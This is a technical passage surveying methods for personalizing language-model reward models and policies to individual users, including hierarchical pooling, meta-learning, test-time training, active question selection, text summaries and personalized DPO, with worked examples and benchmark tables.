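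Another remedy is a prior with heavier tails, such as Student's t-distribution, which shrinks small deviations from the population mean but leaves large, well-supported ones mostly alone. The population mean can also depend on what the developer knows about the person. In the hierarchical models of Arcanjo and colleagues, this raised accuracy before the model had seen any of a person's choices from 71.1% to 78.3% for London trips and from 46.1% to 54.0% for beer, but by less than two points on the other five datasets. Using such information can repeat the problem on a smaller scale, since someone unlike the rest of their demographic group will be pulled towards that group.

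A badly estimated covariance can make the estimates worse for any user. In the shrinkage example, the true variance between people is 0.25. If the model uses 0.01 instead, it pools too much and barely adapts to the person, so its estimate after 64 measurements is 0.29 when it should be −0.7. If it uses 4, it pools too little and fits noise as if it were the person's preferences, so its estimate reaches −0.7 after only four measurements, when it should still be 0.2.

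Estimating the covariance Σ well takes many people, not just many comparisons. With ten basis rewards, Σ has 55 separate entries, and with 50 dimensions it has 1,275. The 20 seen users in the TL;DR tests are too few for even the smaller matrix. Arcanjo and colleagues found that hierarchical models fitted to very small surveys were badly overconfident. This may be partly because they used a single average estimate of Σ for new users, which ignores the uncertainty in that estimate.

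With few people, it is safer to estimate one variance per weight, or a single variance for all weights, and add correlations only if they improve predictions for held-out users. A prior on Σ can keep the variances from collapsing to zero, and averaging predictions over many sampled values of Σ accounts for the remaining uncertainty about it. Developers should check the logistic loss separately for users who often disagree with the majority, because too much pooling can make predictions worse for these users while barely changing the average loss.

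## Adapting to a new user from a few comparisons

The simplest way to adapt a trained model to a new user is to freeze the shared parameters and fit only that user's weights to their support set. In the earlier example with two basis rewards, response A scores (2, 0) and response B scores (0, 1), so A minus B is (2, −1). Suppose a new user starts with weights of (0.5, 0.5). Their reward is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, and the model gives them a 38% probability of choosing B.

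If they do choose B, the model's error is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. A gradient step of size 0.1 changes the weights by:

0.1 × 0.62 × (−2, 1) = (−0.12, 0.06)

The new weights are (0.38, 0.56), and the probability of B rises to 45%. A second step on the same comparison raises it to 52%, and further steps move it towards 100%. The step size and number of steps therefore control how much the model learns from one choice, much as the prior variance does in partial pooling.

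The result also depends on the starting weights. From (0, 0), the same step would give (−0.1, 0.05). Suppose response C scores 1 higher than response D on both basis rewards. For the user who started at (0.5, 0.5), the model still gives C a reward 0.94 higher than D's. For the user who started at zero, it gives C a reward 0.05 lower, so a single choice has made the model favour a response that is worse on both basis rewards. PReF can make this mistake with a user's first answers, because Shenfeld and colleagues penalize the weights' distance from zero rather than from an average user's weights.

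### Training the starting point

Meta-learning trains the shared parameters so that a few such steps work well. Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine proposed the best-known version, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), in 2017. Applied to user weights, it splits each training user's comparisons into a support set and a query set, then alternates between two loops:

- The inner loop copies the shared starting weights w₀ and takes one or a few gradient steps on the user's support set, which gives w_u.
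- The outer loop measures the loss of w_u on the query set, then changes w₀ and the basis rewards to reduce it.

The outer loop trains the weights to predict well after the inner step, whereas ordinary training looks for weights that already predict well. The outer loop therefore has to differentiate through the inner step. It can also learn how much a choice should change the model's predictions. For example, doubling the basis rewards and halving all the weights leaves every prediction unchanged, but the next step of plain gradient descent then moves the reward gap four times as far. FSPO applies meta-learning to the policy instead of the reward model.

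*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this approach in Meta Reward Modeling (MRM). MRM computes two basis rewards from the features of a frozen reward model and takes one inner step per user. A tenth of each person's training comparisons form the support set, and the rest are the query set. On TL;DR, the model was therefore trained to adapt from 10 or 15 comparisons. In PRISM, people had an average of six conversations each and half of these were reserved for testing, so the support set was probably a single comparison.

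The outer loop gives more weight to users who are still hard to predict after the inner step. Each user's query loss L_u is multiplied by:

σ((L_u − τ) / γ)

The threshold τ is the median loss in the batch, and γ is 0.5. Training used batches of two users. If their losses are 0.5 and 0.9, the median is 0.7 and the weights are 0.40 and 0.60, so the user with the higher loss counts one and a half times as much. This can help people with unusual tastes, but a high loss can also mean that someone answers carelessly, and then training gives more weight to noisy answers.

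Cai and colleagues divided the users into equal seen and unseen groups 20 times. Unseen TL;DR users supplied 50 comparisons each. These are the average accuracies on unseen users:

| Method | PRISM | TL;DR, 100 per seen user | TL;DR, 150 per seen user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 64.2% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% | 68.8% |
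| MRM | 64.9% | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| MRM with a newer frozen model | 65.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |

With the older frozen model, which most of the baselines also used, MRM beat the population model by 0.7 points on PRISM and by 1.2 to 1.3 on TL;DR. The larger leads in the last row are partly due to better features.

Without meta-learning, MRM's accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, below the population model's, so fitting user weights to so few comparisons reduced accuracy unless the model had been trained for it. Without the extra weight on hard users, accuracy was 64.5%. For the least accurate tenth of unseen users, accuracy was 38% with the full method and 37% without that weighting. Averages for this group can fall below 50% partly by chance, because selecting the lowest scores favors users with unlucky results. If every user's true accuracy were 65% and each had ten test comparisons, the lowest tenth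 would still average about 37%.

Comparing models with different numbers of basis rewards gives a better idea of how much the user-specific part contributes. With only one basis reward, all users get the same ranking unless a user's weight is negative, so the model is almost a population model trained by the same procedure. Cai and colleagues found that adding a second basis reward helped only slightly, and that adding more brought no noticeable gain.

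In tests that varied the number of comparisons from each unseen user, every method's accuracy rose steadily with more comparisons. MRM stayed ahead throughout, with a clear lead when there were very few comparisons, while LoRe improved noticeably only with more. MRM's lead with almost no data suggests a better starting point, which is useful but comes from the population part of the model.

### Reading the support set in one pass

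A model can also adapt without gradient steps by taking the support set as input and predicting the person's other choices. *Group Preference Optimization* (GPO), by Siyan Zhao, John Dang and Aditya Grover (2023), does this for groups of people, using a transformer alongside the main language model. In each training round, the transformer receives some of one group's preferences as context and predicts the rest. The number of context examples varies at random, so the transformer learns to work with both small and large support sets. Its architecture can ensure that the order of the examples doesn't matter.

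Unlike VPL, GPO doesn't have to compress the support set into one vector before scoring. Adding a user takes no training and no stored parameters. But in MRM, a small enough gradient step after the user chooses B always raises B's score, while GPO has to learn from data what a choice implies, and training may not teach it to raise B's score. In the tests by Cai and colleagues, GPO equalled the population model on PRISM and beat it by 0.2 to 0.4 points on TL;DR.

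Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, examined this weakness in reward models that read a user's past comparisons as part of the prompt. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some of a simulated user's comparisons without changing the texts, and kept only the cases where the new labels implied the opposite choice on the test pair. In these cases, the models changed only 14% of the predictions they had originally got right.

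The models used the comparisons in some way. On UF-P-2, one with 0.5 billion parameters fitted 97% of its training choices with the comparisons and 48% without them, but it scored only 53% on new pairs. Wang and colleagues suspect that such models rely on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before. Each training example came with four comparisons from a pool of 100, so the combination could have helped the model memorize the answer. Telling the model to pay attention to the labels raised the share of changed predictions from 7% to 9% on UF-P-2 but lowered it from 21% to 8% on UF-P-4.

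### Writing the choices into the weights

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is preference-aligned test-time training, or P-TTT. It gives each user a temporary version of one weight matrix W in every sixth layer. For each comparison in the support set, the model reads both responses and records the vectors k⁺ and k⁻ that enter this matrix at the last token of the chosen and rejected response. It then makes the update:

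W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here η is 0.5, and v is a direction derived from the weights that produce the final score. The update is a gradient step on an objective that a formula can solve, so adapting requires no backward pass through the network. The model applies the personal matrix only at the last token of the response it is scoring.

Every update uses the same v, so a matrix's total change has rank one, however many comparisons the user supplies. In a simplified model with one layer, the score of a response with vector k rises in proportion to:

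(sum of k⁺ − k⁻ over the support set) · k

A response therefore gets a higher adjustment if it resembles what the person chose more than what they rejected. P-TTT adds this adjustment to the shared model's score, which avoids the error with responses C and D. The update has the same direction as one gradient step on a user vector that starts at zero, but an ordinary gradient step is smaller when the model already expected the choice, and this update is not. Training adjusts the shared parameters so that predictions improve after the update, as in the outer loop of MAML.

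In the simplified model, swapping all the labels exactly reverses the personal part of the score, so the prediction changes whenever the personal part outweighs the shared part. P-TTT changed 78% of its predictions in the label test. Such a high rate suits simulated users with opposed tastes, but real people agree on many pairs, and on those the shared part should usually outweigh the personal part.

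Wang and colleagues compared P-TTT with eight baselines, giving each simulated user four comparisons. These are the accuracies of the main ones with the 0.5-billion-parameter model:

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| GPO | 50.5% | 55.4% | 50.3% |
| VPL | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
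| VPL with swapped comparisons, from Kim and Kim | 52.7% | 58.8% | 50.2% |
| MRM | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

The other two baselines, a written summary of the user's preferences and an earlier form of test-time training that learns to predict the next word, scored far below P-TTT. With a 1-billion-parameter model, P-TTT scored 2.3 to 5.1 points higher than MRM. Replacing its objective with next-word prediction lowered accuracy on UF-P-2 to 50.1%, so the gain depends on using the choices themselves.

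The test is easy in that the simulated users never choose carelessly and the UF-P users are the same in training and testing. On UF-P-2, a single comparison is in principle enough to tell the two users apart. The scores on PersonalLLM are oddly low. The population model scored at chance there, while the one that Bose and colleagues tested on very diverse users scored 86%, though with a larger frozen model and responses that differed more clearly. P-TTT has not yet shown a gain on real people.

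P-TTT scored responses 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as the model with comparisons in its prompt and 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning on the user's comparisons. The advantage over fine-tuning would be smaller in a service that fine-tuned once and reused the result until the user made more choices, because Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning for every test pair.

### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

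All these methods take the support set as given. A service that can ask its own questions can learn more from the same number of answers. Shenfeld and colleagues choose the pair of responses whose reward gap is most uncertain for the user. If Δ is the difference between the two responses on the basis rewards, the uncertainty is proportional to:

√(Δᵀ H⁻¹ Δ), where H = βI + sum of p(1 − p) Δ Δᵀ over the pairs already answered

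The matrix H adds up the information from each answer, p is the currently predicted probability that the user chooses the first response in the pair, and β is the strength of the penalty on the weights. Suppose β is 1 and the user has answered only the question about A and B. Another pair with the same difference, (2, −1), would have an uncertainty of 1.5. A pair that differs by (1, 2), an equally large difference in an untested direction, would have an uncertainty of 2.2, so PReF would choose that pair.

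The ideal comparison is between two responses that differ only along the direction in which the user's weights are least certain. Shenfeld and colleagues propose steering a language model to write one response towards each end of that direction. With simulated users, 15 comparisons selected for uncertainty worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

PReF's rule doesn't account for how predictable the answer to the next question is. With weights of (0.38, 0.56), the model gives an 82% probability that the user will choose the better response in the (1, 2) pair. That question is still worth asking, but PReF would rate a larger difference in the same direction as more uncertain, even though the answer would be more predictable. Peng and colleagues avoid this by selecting questions for their expected information.

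Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the procedure on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. After answering 15 selected questions each, the volunteers preferred personalized responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time, measured on 15 other questions chosen at random and used only for testing. The researchers did not learn any volunteer's preferences from random questions for comparison, so the saving from selecting questions remains untested on real people.

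### Adding responses without labels

Comparing responses takes up the user's time, but a language model can easily generate more responses. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei et al., 2026) uses a shared pool of single responses with no preference labels. For each user, the reward model predicts which of these responses the person would like or dislike, then trains on its confident predictions together with the user's real comparisons.

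A reward model's scores are comparable only within a prompt. Suppose a user's chosen and rejected responses score 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but no single threshold separates chosen from rejected responses, because the rejected response to the first prompt scores far above the chosen response to the second. The ordinary loss depends only on the score difference within each pair, so it does not penalize this.

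PerSPL adds a small penalty on the squared mean of each pair's scores:

penalty = ((r(chosen) + r(rejected)) / 2)²

Centring both pairs on zero gives each pair scores of 0.5 and −0.5, so a threshold at zero separates chosen from rejected responses. Xu and colleagues prove that the average loss for comparing a chosen response with a rejected one from another prompt exceeds the ordinary loss by at most a quarter of the variance of the pair means. However, centring treats the better of two poor responses as liked, even though "chosen" only means better than the alternative.

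For each user, PerSPL then fits a curve that can only rise, mapping a response's score to the probability that the response was chosen. It labels responses as liked if their probability is above a threshold, such as 0.8, and as disliked if it is below 0.2, and leaves out the rest. It then retrains the model from scratch on the real and guessed labels and repeats the process.

In four tests on TL;DR and on simulated users from HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses that people rated on five qualities, adding the unlabelled responses lowered accuracy on seen users by 2.9 to 6.5 points without centring and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with centring. For unseen users, the gains with centring were 0.0 to 0.6 points, and just one of the four was clearly above zero.

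The complete method was nevertheless the most accurate in every main comparison. These are the results for unseen users on real people's choices:

| Method | TL;DR, 50 comparisons per new user | Chatbot Arena, 12 comparisons per new user |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model, no further training | 64.6% | 76.9% |
| Population model | 64.3% | 78.1% |
| LoRe | 68.4% | 78.4% |
| MRM | 69.8% | 77.2% |
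| PerSPL | 70.1% | 81.0% |

The TL;DR column uses 100 comparisons per seen user. PerSPL's 5.8-point lead over the population model in that column is probably inflated, because the population model did no better than the frozen model it started from and its accuracy varied by 3.8 points between runs. Cai and colleagues reached 67.8% with a population model on the same kind of split, even though they used older features. Measured against that result, PerSPL's lead would be about two points.

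The Chatbot Arena result is more promising, but it comes from only 38 people and 571 test comparisons. About half of those comparisons belong to unseen users in any run, so PerSPL's 2.7-point lead over LoRe means it predicted roughly eight more choices correctly. Xu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 1.1 to 4.3 points, but this covers only the variation from dividing the same 38 people differently in five runs. They did not test PerSPL without the unlabelled responses on these data, so the lead may come from something other than those responses.

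### When to stay with the population model

On Chatbot Arena, MRM scored 0.9 points below the population model with 12 comparisons from each new user. On PRISM, LoRe scored 1.1 points below the population model and PAL scored 2.8 points below it. Careless choices are one likely cause. If people flip 11% of their choices, a set of five comparisons has a 44% chance of containing at least one flipped choice, and a set of ten has a 69% chance. A small set may also cover only one topic or provide no information about some of the user's weights.

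More comparisons don't always improve accuracy much. When Xu and colleagues increased the support set from 10 to 50 comparisons for simulated HelpSteer2 users, PerSPL's accuracy across seen and unseen users rose from 65.5% to 66.0%, while MRM's stayed at 64.7%.

A developer can't tell from one new user's data whether adaptation helps that person. Suppose the adapted model and the population model disagree on 10% of pairs, and the adapted model is right on 60% of those. The adapted model is then two percentage points more accurate, but it takes about 1,000 test comparisons for that difference to be twice its standard error. One user with ten comparisons falls far short of that, but ten held-out comparisons from each of 100 validation users would be enough if the errors within each user are not too strongly correlated.

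Developers can therefore make the decision separately for each support set size, such as 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. For each size, they adapt the model to the validation users and choose how much of the adaptation to keep:

weights used = w₀ + s × (w_u − w₀)

With s = 0, every user keeps the starting weights, and with s = 1, the model adapts fully. The best s has the lowest held-out loss. If no value clearly beats s = 0 at five comparisons, users with five comparisons should get unpersonalized scores. The starting weights should also predict as well as a separately trained population model. If they don't, adaptation may only be making up for a poor starting point, and the population model is the better choice until adapting on a larger support set beats it.

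## Describing the user in words instead of numbers

A service can often learn about a new user by asking them, before they have compared any responses. Participants in PRISM, for example, wrote a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model before their first conversation. A reward model can read this description along with the prompt and response. The score is then r(x, y, z), where z is text about the person instead of a vector. This text can be written by the person or by a language model that is given their past choices.

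### What text gains and loses

Text descriptions have an advantage for new users, because a user vector can't be learned until the user has made some comparisons. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how much information about a user helps by having OpenAI's o3 model predict choices from a sample of PRISM. It was right 62.4% of the time with no information about the user, 63.2% with the person's self-description and 64.2% with their stated wishes for how an AI should respond. Accuracy was 66.2% when those wishes were combined with the person's ratings of qualities such as factuality and a persona inferred from their past choices.

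Users can also read a written description of their preferences and correct it, for example if it wrongly says "prefers short answers". They can't do this with the 512 numbers in a VPL vector. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) suggests letting users edit their summaries but does not test this.

The drawback is that a text description adds tokens to every call. As with soft tokens, the model has to process each response again for every person. It also has to process the description, unless the service has stored the intermediate results. If each response has 100 tokens, the median PRISM participant's 19 comparisons take at least 3,800 tokens, while a three-sentence summary takes fewer than 100.

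Some preferences are hard to put into words. For example, a user may reliably prefer one tone to another without being able to name the difference. In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that text summaries work less well for abstract preferences because these are often implicit. Their method maps each comparison to the nearest vector in a shared, learned set.

### Training the summarizer and the reward model together

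Nam and colleagues developed PLUS (preference learning using summarization). Its summarizer, a 3-billion-parameter language model, condenses a person's past conversations into a short summary z. A reward model then takes z and a response as input and outputs a score.

The usual logistic loss can train the reward model directly. It can't train the summarizer in the same way, because a summary consists of separate words and there is no gradient through the choice of a word. PLUS therefore uses reinforcement learning. Once the summary is complete, the summarizer receives this reward:

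reward = log σ(r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, rejected, z))

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 2.2 higher than the rejected one when given one summary, but scores both responses the same when given another. The first summary gets a reward of −0.11 and the second gets −0.69, so training makes the first more likely.

Each round of training has three steps:

1. The summarizer writes summaries for a batch of users, each paired with one of the user's comparisons.
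2. The summarizer's parameters change to make the summaries with higher rewards more likely.
3. The reward model's parameters change to predict the choices better from the same summaries.

The summarizer's reward changes as the reward model learns, so PLUS trains the summarizer with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change it. *RLPF* (2024) had also trained a summarizer with reinforcement learning, but its reward came from a frozen language model's predictions of the user's next activity.

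These accuracies are for a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model. In the pets data, half of the simulated users prefer cats and half prefer dogs. In the "new pets" test, the simulated users prefer birds or rabbits instead.

| Method | Pets | New pets | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 44.2% | 49.5% | 58.1% | 53.5% | 59.8% |
| Population model that also learns the rewards' variance | 46.2% | 49.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% | 61.8% |
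| VPL | 100% | 44.8% | 58.4% | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 100% | 72.5% | 59.6% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| Summaries from an untrained summarizer | 96.2% | 85.8% | 59.9% | 56.9% | 61.3% |
| PLUS | 99.8% | 93.7% | 69.4% | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| User's own preferences stated in words | 100% | 100% | 69.1% | 70.6% | 62.6% |

The pets tests show that a text summary can express a new preference that a vector can't. VPL learned to separate cat lovers from dog lovers, but its vectors were useless for someone who likes rabbits. A summary can name rabbits, and the reward model can already interpret the word.

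On UF-P-2, PLUS did as well as a reward model that was given the user's true preference. Its summaries had identified the users, and the remaining errors came from judging the responses. Training both the summarizer and the reward model was essential on this dataset, where a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on GPT-4o's summaries scored only 59.3%. On UF-P-4, the same approach scored 60.8%, within two points of PLUS.

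PRISM is the only column with real people. There, PLUS scored 3.1 points higher than the ordinary population model, but only 1.1 points higher than the version that also learns the variance, which uses no information about individuals. A reward model given people's survey ratings of qualities such as creativity and factuality scored 62.6%, so a short questionnaire helped about as much as a summary of five conversations. All of these users were in the training data. Nam and colleagues report that PLUS, VPL and including past comparisons in the prompt all performed poorly on unseen PRISM users, so being able to describe a new user doesn't guarantee that the reward model can use the description.

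The training objective doesn't require a summary to be true or its words to keep their usual meaning. Training could produce a code in which, for example, the summarizer writes "detailed" for every user who values honesty, and the reward model interprets it that way. The summaries seem to keep some ordinary meaning, because they also helped models that had not trained with them. GPT-4o's accuracy on new PRISM users rose from 65.9% to 72.1% with the summaries. GPT-4.1, the stronger judge, scored 74.4% on new users with or without them.

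PLUS can also summarize conversations in which nobody compared responses. When the summarizer saw only the responses that simulated users had chosen, accuracy was 68.3% on UF-P-2 and 62.5% on UF-P-4, about the same as with full comparisons. Real chat histories would be less informative, because they contain the model's responses whether or not the user liked them. In PRISM-X, which the next section covers, Kirk and colleagues gave summaries of real users to a policy.

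### Personas checked against a person's choices

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* builds a description without training a summarizer. It works in three steps:

1. A language model sees two responses from a person's past comparisons, guesses which one the person preferred and explains why. The method discards explanations that led to a wrong guess. It repeats this ten times on random subsets of the comparisons and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices by the same person.
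2. The language model turns these explanations into a persona.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the method repeats the search to find the past comparisons that are most useful as examples.

The final prompt contains the persona and the examples, and either a language model judge or a fine-tuned reward model can take it as input.

The checks are weak when there is little data, and users in this study typically supplied 5 to 15 comparisons to learn from. A random guess between two responses is right half the time, so half of all baseless explanations pass the first check. If the second check uses three comparisons, a worthless set of explanations has a one in eight chance of predicting all three correctly. In ten attempts, there is a 74% chance that at least one such set will do so.

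The resulting personas were not very specific to the users they described. GPT-4o-mini compared each persona with what PRISM participants had said they wanted from a language model. Personas written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model matched the right person 56% of the time and a randomly chosen person about 46%.

The examples helped more than the personas. With the 70-billion-parameter model as a judge, accuracy on Chatbot Arena was 56.7% with no information about the user, 53.7% with the persona alone, and 62.0% with the examples, whether or not the persona was added. On PRISM, the persona alone again gave no gain, while the examples raised accuracy from 54.4% to 57.8%. This fits the concern that a written description leaves out part of what a person's choices reveal.

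A fine-tuned population model scored higher than any of these judges at the same size, with 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM. Adding personas raised these scores to 72.2% and 64.0%, well within the margin of error. *SynthesizeMe* therefore recommends the method mainly for judges that work from a prompt. The tests used pairs on which five language-model judges often disagreed, so they were harder than a random sample.

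### Scoring criteria written for each case

Someone may want short answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation, which a fixed persona can't capture. P-GenRM writes a new persona for each request, based on the person's past comparisons and any preferences they have stated. It then writes weighted criteria and scores each response on them. If brevity has a weight of 0.6 and warmth a weight of 0.4, a response that scores 8 for brevity and 5 for warmth gets 6.8 overall, and one that scores 5 and 9 gets 6.6.

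Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained the model in three stages. They first trained it to imitate evaluations written by o3. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for scoring the chosen response higher, plus up to 0.5 if a judge found that the model's reasoning covered the user's stated preferences. The model did not see those preferences, so it had to infer them from the user's choices. In the last stage, they gradually added more hard pairs and rewarded only correct predictions.

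P-GenRM can also average several evaluations of the same response. Some use the person's own history. Others use the histories of similar users, whom the method finds by converting personas into vectors and sorting them into 50 clusters. The final score is:

score = average over own evaluations + average over similar users' evaluations

The two averages get equal weight no matter how much data a person has supplied. Partial pooling would instead give that person's own evaluations more weight as the person supplied more comparisons.

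The tests used the same benchmark as SynthesizeMe, at two model sizes:

| Method | Chatbot Arena, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned population model | 67.2% | 71.1% | 63.3% | 63.4% |
| The same model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 72.1% | 62.8% | 63.7% |
| VPL | 58.1% | 59.0% | 58.3% | 59.7% |
| PAL | 57.3% | 59.4% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| P-GenRM, one evaluation | 72.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% | 66.2% |
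| P-GenRM, 16 own and 8 similar | 75.9% | Not reported | 68.1% | Not reported |

Zhang, Lin and colleagues report that P-GenRM beats the model with SynthesizeMe by an average of 2.31 points. It leads the fine-tuned population model by 5.5 and 2.3 points on Chatbot Arena and by 2.1 and 2.8 points on PRISM. The Chatbot Arena figures have standard errors of about two points. The population model beat VPL and PAL by several points throughout, partly because it could also train on comparisons from people with too little data for personalization.

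These leads don't show how much the user information contributed. P-GenRM was trained with reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before scoring, while the population model outputs a score directly. The main results don't include a fair baseline, which would be the same model trained in the same way without any user information.

Averaging added another 3 points. The results for different mixtures of evaluations show where this gain came from:

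| Evaluations averaged | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 own | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 8 own | 73.6% | 65.8% |
| 4 own and 4 similar | 73.7% | 66.2% |
| 32 own | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 own and 8 similar | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 own and 16 similar | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 8 similar | 66.9% | 57.7% |

With the total kept at eight evaluations, replacing half of the person's own with those of similar users added 0.1 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.4 on PRISM. Most of the 3-point gain therefore came from averaging out noise in the model's writing, which could also help an unpersonalized judge. Similar users' evaluations alone did much worse than a single evaluation from the person's own history. This suggests that the model uses individual information, although the similar users' personas may also have suited the request less well. The best mixture requires the model to write 24 evaluations of every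 response.

### When a user's history makes predictions worse

Most datasets mix personal taste with general quality, since people tend to prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to hold quality fixed in *Personalized RewardBench*. They took 2,830 questions, each from a different user and with a list of points the user wanted covered. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that covered these points and another that avoided them. Five annotators then rated the responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers regenerated the unsatisfactory ones.

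On the personal points, preferred responses averaged 4.8 to 4.9 and rejected ones 1.4 to 1.5. The two were much closer in accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, with preferred responses rated 4.9 to 5.0 and rejected ones 4.3 to 4.7. The best reward model scored 72% to 76% across three subject areas without any information about the user, partly because many of the points are things that anyone asking the question would want. Gemini-3-Flash scored 98% to 99% with the list of points in its prompt.

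Ma and colleagues then added the user's ten most relevant past questions to the prompts of existing reward models, and accuracy fell. Those models had trained only on prompts and responses, so the added history was unfamiliar. It also listed the user's questions without showing which answers the user had liked, so the models had to infer preferences for the current question.

Adding a planner fixed the loss of accuracy caused by the user's raw history. The planner is a language model trained to turn the question and the history into a list of points the user would probably want covered. When the reward models received this list instead of the raw history, their accuracy was often higher than with no history at all.

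A language model can write a persona from a person's history for a reward model to read. Training reward models to use these personas improved 12 of 15 results for models with 8 billion parameters but only 5 of 15 for models with 3 billion. The most accurate model in all three areas was an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 3 billion parameters that did not read the persona.

### Turning weights into sentences that people can edit

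An estimate of a user's preferences can also be both a vector and a description. Wojtowicz and colleagues ask a language model for reasons to choose each option in a sample of pairs, and group the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as emotional depth for films. The language model compares options on each dimension, and for each dimension a regression then finds the direction in a text encoder's 4,096-number embedding that best predicts the results. A person's weights apply only to these directions. Naming the dimensions before fitting anyone's weights avoids the ambiguity of naming learned basis rewards afterwards.

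After each choice, the system shows the person a few sentences about what the choice seems to imply, for example that they love highly emotional films. The sentences cover the dimensions on which the two options differed most. In one version, people keep or remove each sentence, and in the other, they can change the preference it states on a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love".

The system averages this feedback into a vector θ̄, then finds the weights θ that minimize:

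logistic loss on the choices + (λ/2) ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) ‖θ − θ̄‖²

The last term pulls the weights towards what the person said, much as partial pooling pulls them towards the population mean. If λ is 1, μ is 3 and the feedback gives a dimension a value of 0.8, the two penalties alone would set its weight to 0.6. The person's choices move the weight up or down from there.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two preregistered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. In both, weights limited to the named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than weights limited to random directions. Participants' edits sometimes raised accuracy further, and more consistently improved how they rated the results. In direct comparisons, participants preferred the method's profiles of them and considered its predictions more accurate. Neither experiment used chatbot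 responses.

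## Training a policy for each user without a reward model

Most of the methods described so far produce a score, which the developer must then use to train or steer a language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

### The reward inside a policy

Ordinary RLHF looks for a policy π that earns a high reward without moving far from a reference model π_ref, usually the model before tuning. It maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the two. The best policy for a given reward has a known form, which Li and colleagues use as their starting point:

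π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all responses to prompt x add up to one. Solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The rest depends only on the response's probabilities under the tuned and reference models, and DPO uses it in the usual logistic loss. Suppose tuning has made the chosen response four times as likely as it was under the reference model and the rejected response half as likely. With β = 0.5, the reward gap is 0.5 × (log 4 − log 0.5) = 1.04, so the predicted probability of the person's choice is 74%.

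Pooling data across users causes the same problem with or without a reward model. Li and colleagues prove that a flexible enough policy trained on pooled data learns the same population-wide probabilities as a pooled reward model.

Personalized DPO gives the policy a user embedding u as well as the prompt, so π(y | x) becomes π(y | x, u), while the reference model stays the same for everyone. User u's reward then differs from the generic user's by β log(π(y | x, u) / π(y | x, u₀)), where u₀ is the generic user's embedding, plus a term that cancels when comparing responses to the same prompt. The personal part of the reward therefore depends on how much more likely the response is under the user's embedding than under the generic one. If the user's embedding doubles the probability of one response and leaves the other's unchanged, the predicted probability that the user prefers the first response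 rises from 50% to 59% at β = 0.5.

P-DPO trains the user vectors and the policy together, with the soft tokens and the generic user of P-RLHF. The total loss is still α · ℓ(u) + (1 − α) · ℓ(u₀), but ℓ now compares log-ratios instead of scores:

ℓ(u) = −log σ(β log(π(y₁ | x, u) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x, u) / π_ref(y₂ | x)))

Here y₁ is the chosen response and y₂ is the rejected one. Bose and colleagues also describe a reward-free version of LoRe. Under the formula for the best policy, a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on two basis rewards should get a policy proportional to π₁^0.8 × π₂^0.2, where π₁ and π₂ are the best policies for the first and second basis rewards.

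### FSPO: the support set as context

P-DPO treats every new user as the generic user. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) instead puts a few of the user's labelled comparisons, called the support set, in the prompt, so the policy can adapt to that user without further training. It treats each user as a separate task, as in meta-learning. Each training round picks a user, puts a few of their comparisons in the prompt, and trains the policy to favour the response the same user chose in another comparison. The comparisons in the prompt change from round to round, so the policy has to learn to use whichever ones it gets.

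The loss comes from a relative of DPO called IPO. If h is the log-ratio for the chosen response minus the log-ratio for the rejected one, the loss is:

(h − 1 / (2β))²

DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, so training on perfectly consistent choices keeps pushing the two responses' probabilities apart. IPO has a finite target for h, which is 100 at the recommended β of 0.005. In an extended version, the policy first writes a description of the user from the comparisons, then answers with that description in its context.

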